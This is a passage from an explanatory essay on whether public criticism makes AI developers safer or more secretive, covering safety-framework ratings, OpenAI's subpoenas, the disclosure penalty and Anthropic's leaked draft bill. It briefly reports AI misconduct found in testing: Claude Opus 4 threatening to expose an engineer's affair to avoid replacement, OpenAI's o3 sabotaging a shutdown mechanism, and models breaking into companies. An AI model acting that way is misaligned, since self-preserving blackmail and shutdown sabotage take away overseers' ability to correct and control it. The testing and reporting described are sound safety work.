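Anthropic's framework promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Stelling and colleagues later examined the framework and gave Anthropic 90% for its protection of staff who speak up, a score only one other company received.

Samin also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety framework. This charge is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare versions of the framework. Stelling and colleagues independently noted that the company had relaxed a security requirement before releasing a model that had to meet it. They said Anthropic should have justified the change in advance.

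In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained the decision at length. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, set out the reasoning on LessWrong. Stelling and colleagues cited this as a more open way to change a framework, while the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse the change. Both can be right, because one judgment is about how Anthropic explained the change and the other is about the change itself.

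Samin's broadest conclusion, that Anthropic is untrustworthy, depends on what the separate charges show when taken together. Several documented retreats are a good reason to want firmer commitments from the company. They are weaker evidence of what its leaders privately intended, because the documents could look the same whether the leaders sincerely changed their minds or never meant what they said.

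### How critiques go wrong

Selective quotation can make an accurate critique misleading. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Sam Altman wrote on X that it was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was more cautious in its own announcement, where it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A critic who quoted only Altman would overstate what OpenAI had found. The fuller quotation does not undermine the Midas Project's allegation, because OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as High despite lacking that evidence.

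Critics may also treat a company's silence about a safety practice as evidence that the practice doesn't exist. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Stelling and colleagues defend giving low scores for undisclosed practices by arguing that companies should publish them. That is a reasonable standard for rating documents, but it doesn't justify saying that a company has no security team because its framework doesn't describe one.

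Funding and rivalry are a problem mainly when readers don't know about them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third in the ratings with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, so readers can check G42's scores more carefully. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, and Encode has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The institute names her and her group, but only readers who follow the news would see why the connection might matter. Neither connection shows that a score is wrong.

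The most tempting mistake for critics is probably to infer a motive from an outcome. OpenAI gained from reading its own rule narrowly, but people also sincerely prefer readings that favour them. A critic can usually leave out the motive without weakening the criticism. "OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and says they were not required" is serious enough, and OpenAI would have to answer it with facts instead of defending its intentions.

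Corrections show whether critics and reporters take such problems seriously. On the day Nolan's article appeared, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moved the company's denial higher, and explained that OpenAI had meant its system card to clarify the framework. The Midas Project did not withdraw its claim, but the first version of the article had given readers a less balanced account of it.

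SaferAI has corrected its method. In its first ratings, in 2024, it counted everything a company published, including research papers and system cards. It later limited itself to safety frameworks, partly because the old method could favour large companies that publish a lot. The change made the comparison fairer but left out more of what companies do.

### Pressures on the critics

Many people who understand frontier AI well enough to criticise a developer have worked at one or may want to. A critic who writes a harsh article could lose a job offer or an invitation to test the next model. Non-profits also depend on a fairly small number of donors, some of whom have friends at the companies or investments in them. These pressures make critics gentler, while the need to attract readers or donations can make them harsher. Both leave little evidence, so nobody can say which has more effect on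 what the public reads.

OpenAI put more visible pressure on its critics in 2025. That October, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena from the company. He said the subpoena demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53. Johnston said that he and the Midas Project had also received subpoenas, seeking records of whom they had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring plan.

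Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, had sued to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Kwon said the brief raised questions about who was funding Encode. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk was backing them.

OpenAI and the public both had a legitimate interest in knowing whether a competitor was paying OpenAI's critics, but a request for funding records would have answered most of that question. Messages with legislators about a safety bill have little to do with who paid for a court brief, and a small organisation has to spend time and legal fees collecting them even if it has nothing to hide. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who had criticised the Right to Warn letter, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem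 great" and said he might be risking his career by saying so.

The episode also shows why a critical group might publish its donors' names before anyone asks. Companies would then have less reason to demand the names, and readers would have less reason to wonder who funds the group.

### Recording good conduct too

Some of these problems would shrink if outsiders saw their job as evaluation rather than opposition. An evaluator decides in advance what to check, then reports the promises a company kept as well as those it broke. Readers can then see that a company broke, say, three of the 40 promises checked and compare that rate with other companies' rates, which they couldn't do with only a list of failures.

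Recording the decisions an evaluator called sound also helps readers judge the evaluator. Someone who only ever finds fault might be accurate, or might find fault with everything. Over time, readers could use the record to tell the difference, just as they would judge a weather forecaster on predictions of dry days as well as rainy ones.

Both ratings already do some of this. The Future of Life Institute lists each leading company's progress beside its recommendations, and credits OpenAI with the best risk assessment of the nine companies even though OpenAI's overall grade fell. Stelling and colleagues use good examples to show what is possible. If one company has promised yearly outside audits, its competitors will find it harder to call such a promise impractical.

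Praise can also be unreliable. A company may write impressive promises to earn a good score, and an evaluator who wants continued access to the company may rate it too generously. Evaluators can reduce both risks by giving credit only for conduct that someone outside the company could check.

An evaluation of the GPT-5.3-Codex release would have been quite different from the allegation. An evaluator would have credited OpenAI for treating the model as High without waiting for proof and for explaining the limits of all three cyber tests, but faulted it for releasing the model under a rule whose meaning it was still explaining.

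## Does public criticism make developers safer or more secretive?

Public criticism has led AI developers to change some decisions, mostly when they had to give up little to do so. It also gives them a reason to disclose less, though there is little evidence yet that it has caused them to. Both effects are hard to measure because a company rarely has only one reason for making a change.

### How criticism could improve a decision

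A company that wants to get the answer right needs no pressure to fix a mistake once a critic points it out. OpenAI, for example, changed its tests of gpt-oss after outside reviewers commented on them.

Criticism can also put pressure on a company through its staff and potential hires. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. The threat is credible because few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do can easily find other work. But this pressure works best on a company whose staff care about safety, so it may have the least effect on the most reckless developer.

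Outside criticism may strengthen employees who already disagree with the company. An engineer who thinks a release is premature can cite a published objection instead of relying only on her own standing. When a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, thezvi published *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* before he had time to read the full bill, partly so that the company's employees could start asking questions.

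Finally, criticism can lead to laws, which bind even companies that ignore their critics. Laws take longer, and Wiblin thinks AI is moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for them.

### The disclosure penalty

The most serious worry about public criticism is that it punishes whichever company discloses the most. Suppose two developers each find ten serious faults in their models, and one publishes all ten while the other publishes two. Reporters then write ten alarming stories about the first and two about the second, although the models are equally bad. This *disclosure penalty* gives the first company a reason to publish less next time.

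Whether companies benefit from disclosing faults depends on what happens to those that hide them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company loses 10 units of reputation if it discloses a fault and 30 if it hides the fault and somebody exposes it. Hiding the fault is better for the company whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. If critics react no more harshly to a hidden fault than to a disclosed one, hiding is better unless exposure is certain.

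Critics can change this calculation by reacting less harshly to faults that a company reports itself, or more harshly to concealment. Whistleblowers and outside testers can change it by making exposure more likely. If the chance of exposure rose to 50%, disclosure would be the better choice whenever being caught hiding a fault would do the company more than 20 units of harm.

Criticism could also push discussion out of public view, because a company that expects a lawsuit may have its lawyers speak for it. In 2025, OpenAI moved part of a public argument into court by subpoenaing its critics. Before its draft bill leaked, Anthropic had shared it with only a few congressional offices, and after the reaction it might show the next draft to even fewer people.

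Pressure may also weaken the company that responds to it. If one developer delays a model because of criticism and a rival doesn't, customers may move to the rival. Anthropic may be worried about falling behind in this way. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic itself plans to test a wait of only 14 days, though it may simply want to try the idea on a small scale first.

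### A test that made headlines

Anthropic drew criticism for its own disclosures in May 2025, when it published a 120-page system card for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic placed the model inside a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead.

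The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) describes the reaction in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. News outlets reported in headlines that the model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". On social media, people attacked Anthropic over another test, in which the model had reported unethical behaviour to the authorities. Some said the results made them distrust both the model and the company.

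Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenario to force Claude to choose between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone, so the result is weak evidence of how often Claude would threaten anybody in ordinary use. It also didn't show that Claude was worse than its rivals. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have believed that Claude often made threats and was worse than other models.

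Sharon Goldman worried that the reaction to the blackmail report would lead other companies to say less about their own models. But her examples of secrecy came before the report, so the reaction can't have caused them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. But in May, OpenAI added some disclosure by opening a website about its safety tests.

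After the coverage, Anthropic still published a detailed account of how its models had broken into real companies in 2026. Before the launch, a product lead at the company had said it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which its openness would put pressure on others to become safer. The business also survived the hostile reaction. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

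The penalty therefore seems real but too small to change the behaviour of a company that markets itself partly on safety. A company with less to gain from a reputation for candour may have decided not to run a similar test, or not to publish the result, and outsiders would probably never know.

The same episode suggests one remedy, which is for outsiders to test every company's models. A company that publishes its own bad results is then less likely to be the only one in the news. That month Palisade Research, an outside testing group, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

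### Is the industry becoming more secretive?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the index's third edition, in which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The scores cover 15 areas, including training data, access to the model and monitoring after release.

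IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each. Within a year, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

The fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed. The researchers revised their criteria for the first time since 2023 and added four companies, which all finished in the bottom half. If those four averaged 20 points, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and adding the four would account for half of the 18-point fall. But some companies did become less open. Meta, for instance, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

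Even if transparency has really fallen, criticism may not be the cause. Companies also have reason to hide their training methods from competitors and their training data because of copyright lawsuits. The index concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

The effect also depends on what is being criticized. Criticizing a company for a fault it disclosed gives it a reason to disclose less, while criticizing its silence gives it a reason to disclose more. When Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents late, British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments, which gave it a reason to publish sooner next time. To find out whether criticism makes companies secretive, researchers would need more than a fall in average disclosure. They would have to compare the change in what a company disclosed after a hostile reaction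 with the change at similar companies over the same period.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Judging whether critics changed a company's decision requires knowing what changed, how soon after the criticism, what reason the company gave, and what else could explain it. OpenAI's reversal over its exit agreements is easy to judge because it came within a week of the first report and had no other obvious explanation. The fight over Anthropic's draft bill is harder to judge.

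In June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was time to move beyond transparency laws to binding regulation, similar to the rules for aircraft. Anthropic also said that unless Congress passed a strong law, states should keep full authority to make their own. The draft that it later circulated in Congress seemed to many readers to ask for less. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

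- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage).
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
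- Developers could pay the outside evaluators who assessed them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result.
- Federal law would replace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress from different parties had introduced in July. The act would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that, under the draft, a court would have to consider how much a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court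 to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

The draft had defenders too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" and said no other frontier company had done as much, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which most earlier proposals would not have done. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that otherwise criticised the draft, approved of the access it gave to evaluators.

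The reaction and the company's later moves followed in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Politico publishes the leaked draft |
| 18 October | Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promises to revise the wording on state laws |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November | Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposes a version that would let stricter state laws survive |
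| 30 November | Amodei proposes that federal law set only a minimum and that states remain free to go further |

Criticism almost certainly caused the promise of 18 October. The promise came within two days, and Cimino answered the critics' main points one by one. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the company would reconsider the damage thresholds and was working on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended the main idea, that a court should decide whether to halt a model.

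The change of position on 30 November has other possible causes. After the election, Anthropic could expect the next Congress to be less willing to override state laws. The Broadband Breakfast article *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) shows that Trahan had moved in the same direction 11 days before Amodei. The critics may also have influenced Trahan, and so deserve some credit for both changes, but the order of events can't establish whether they did.

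Anthropic said the draft had not expressed its intentions precisely enough. If so, the critics corrected the text without changing anyone's mind. Wiblin doubts this. When he wrote, the company had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down, but not to let them halt a model themselves. Amodei's November proposal appears to give states more leeway, but it is an outline in an essay, and the wording of a bill could still remove it.

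Some critics attributed the draft to commercial self-interest, but Anthropic had another reason to be wary of strong federal powers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration had barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock noted that the draft weakened the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse.

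Wiblin accepted that this fear was reasonable and suggested letting state attorneys general take a case to the court as well, so that no single official could block action. A company can most easily use this kind of criticism because it addresses the reason for the decision and offers another way to meet the same concern.

Anthropic was also under pressure from the opposite side. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected that the draft's lower threshold for counting a system as a frontier model could hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). A company criticized from both sides can present its proposal as a sensible compromise, whether or not the proposal is sound.

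### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more public attention than the draft bill, but its effect on the companies is harder to establish. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and on 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). By the next day his post had more than 115 million views.

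The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not fake. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which removes one reason to doubt his sincerity.

Within a week, Amodei had called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman had agreed. Coxon may have hastened the announcement or made it harder for the companies to stay silent, but they had strong reasons to act without him. PBS noted that both companies had already disclosed break-ins by their models that summer and paused some of their evaluations. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had also signed the July letter calling for a slowdown. Amodei's stated reason, that safety work needed time to keep up, was also the letter's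 argument.

His resignation more plausibly encouraged frankness among the people who stayed. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied to him publicly that people there "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). That appeal could hurt the companies if enough people acted on it, but outsiders see few of the resignations and almost none of the declined job offers.

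Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice at the end of November, when it announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The announcement came nearly three months after Coxon left, and it would be very hard to separate his influence from that of the draft bill's critics, the summer's break-ins or Amodei's own views.

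### Criticism that changed little

The Transparency Index has repeatedly criticised developers for saying little about the data and computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects on society. In 2025 it found the whole industry opaque on all four, and said many of these areas had been consistently opaque for three years. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, such as their energy and water use. The ten included Anthropic and AI21 Labs, which differed greatly in their openness on other subjects.

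The companies had little reason to give in. Disclosing details of their training data could help competitors and people suing over copyright, and a low index score is easy to ignore. OpenAI, by contrast, could delete the clause in its exit agreements with little loss. So criticism may work best on decisions that are embarrassing to defend and easy to reverse, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

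### Evidence from other industries

Company-level evidence is better for problems that employees report internally. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. They found that companies whose employees made more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less to settle them. A considerably higher volume of reports (one standard deviation above average) was associated with about 7% fewer lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

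This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and break fewer rules. Lawsuits would also be a poor guide to whether a company is reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe.

A company that records many problems may be better at noticing them, which is another reason not to rank AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose. Employees made these reports in private, so the study doesn't show that public criticism has the same benefits. If anything, it supports the case for protecting frank discussion inside companies, provided that managers act on what they hear.

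### Pressure or cooperation

Wiblin wants sustained pressure from employees who object or resign, reporters who uncover what companies hide, and well-informed critics who explain what is wrong. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing. Some advocates of pressure go further and argue that a developer loses almost nothing by publishing essays, apologizing or making vague promises, and that outsiders should give it credit only for real sacrifices, such as supporting a law that would hurt its business or giving up the right to approve evaluators' reports.

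People who favour cooperation want companies to keep giving outsiders access and speaking candidly. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, for example, depended on the company's consent. A company also has less reason to make concessions if its critics treat every concession as an insult. When Amodei published his November proposal, Representative Greg Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* described the proposal as more detailed than those from other large AI companies. But Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI, so no slower timetable would have satisfied him. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable.

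Advocates of pressure can answer that depending on a developer's consent gives evaluators a reason to soften their conclusions. They can also point to the draft bill. Wiblin objects that by promoting the bill privately, Anthropic made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to oppose it. Almost nobody outside Congress knew about the text until it leaked, so polite engagement could not have corrected it.

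The two approaches conflict less when different people pursue them. An evaluator can work quietly inside a company while reporters and campaigners criticise it from outside, and the prospect of bad publicity may make the company keener to invite the evaluator. Conflict is more likely when one organisation tries to do both, or when a company blames every outsider for what the angriest critic says. Bullock's response to the draft bill avoided this by crediting Anthropic for going further than its competitors and then listing what was wrong with the text. The praise did not weaken his objection to unlicensed evaluators, and Cimino addressed evaluator shopping in his reply.

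### Making every company disclose

A rule requiring every developer to publish the same information would remove much of the disclosure penalty. If both companies in the earlier example had to publish all ten faults, neither could look better by keeping quiet. A developer that already discloses a lot can gain from such a rule, because it forces less open rivals to do the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed SB 53, which imposes such duties on large developers.

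The rule works only if it covers the information that matters. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed assessments of models in internal use from SB 53's public disclosure requirements. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state. This may make the assessments franker, and it spares the companies bad publicity, but outside critics can't examine them.

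Companies may also disagree with regulators about what the rule covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the European AI Office about the Medicare breach. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what companies must report. As long as a company can decide that an incident falls outside the definition, a more cautious competitor that reports a similar one will still be worse off for doing so.

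A duty to publish test results could discourage testing, because a company that never runs a blackmail test has no result to disclose. Lawmakers would therefore have to require the tests as well as the reports. Under Amodei's November outline, tests would be compulsory, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would run them.
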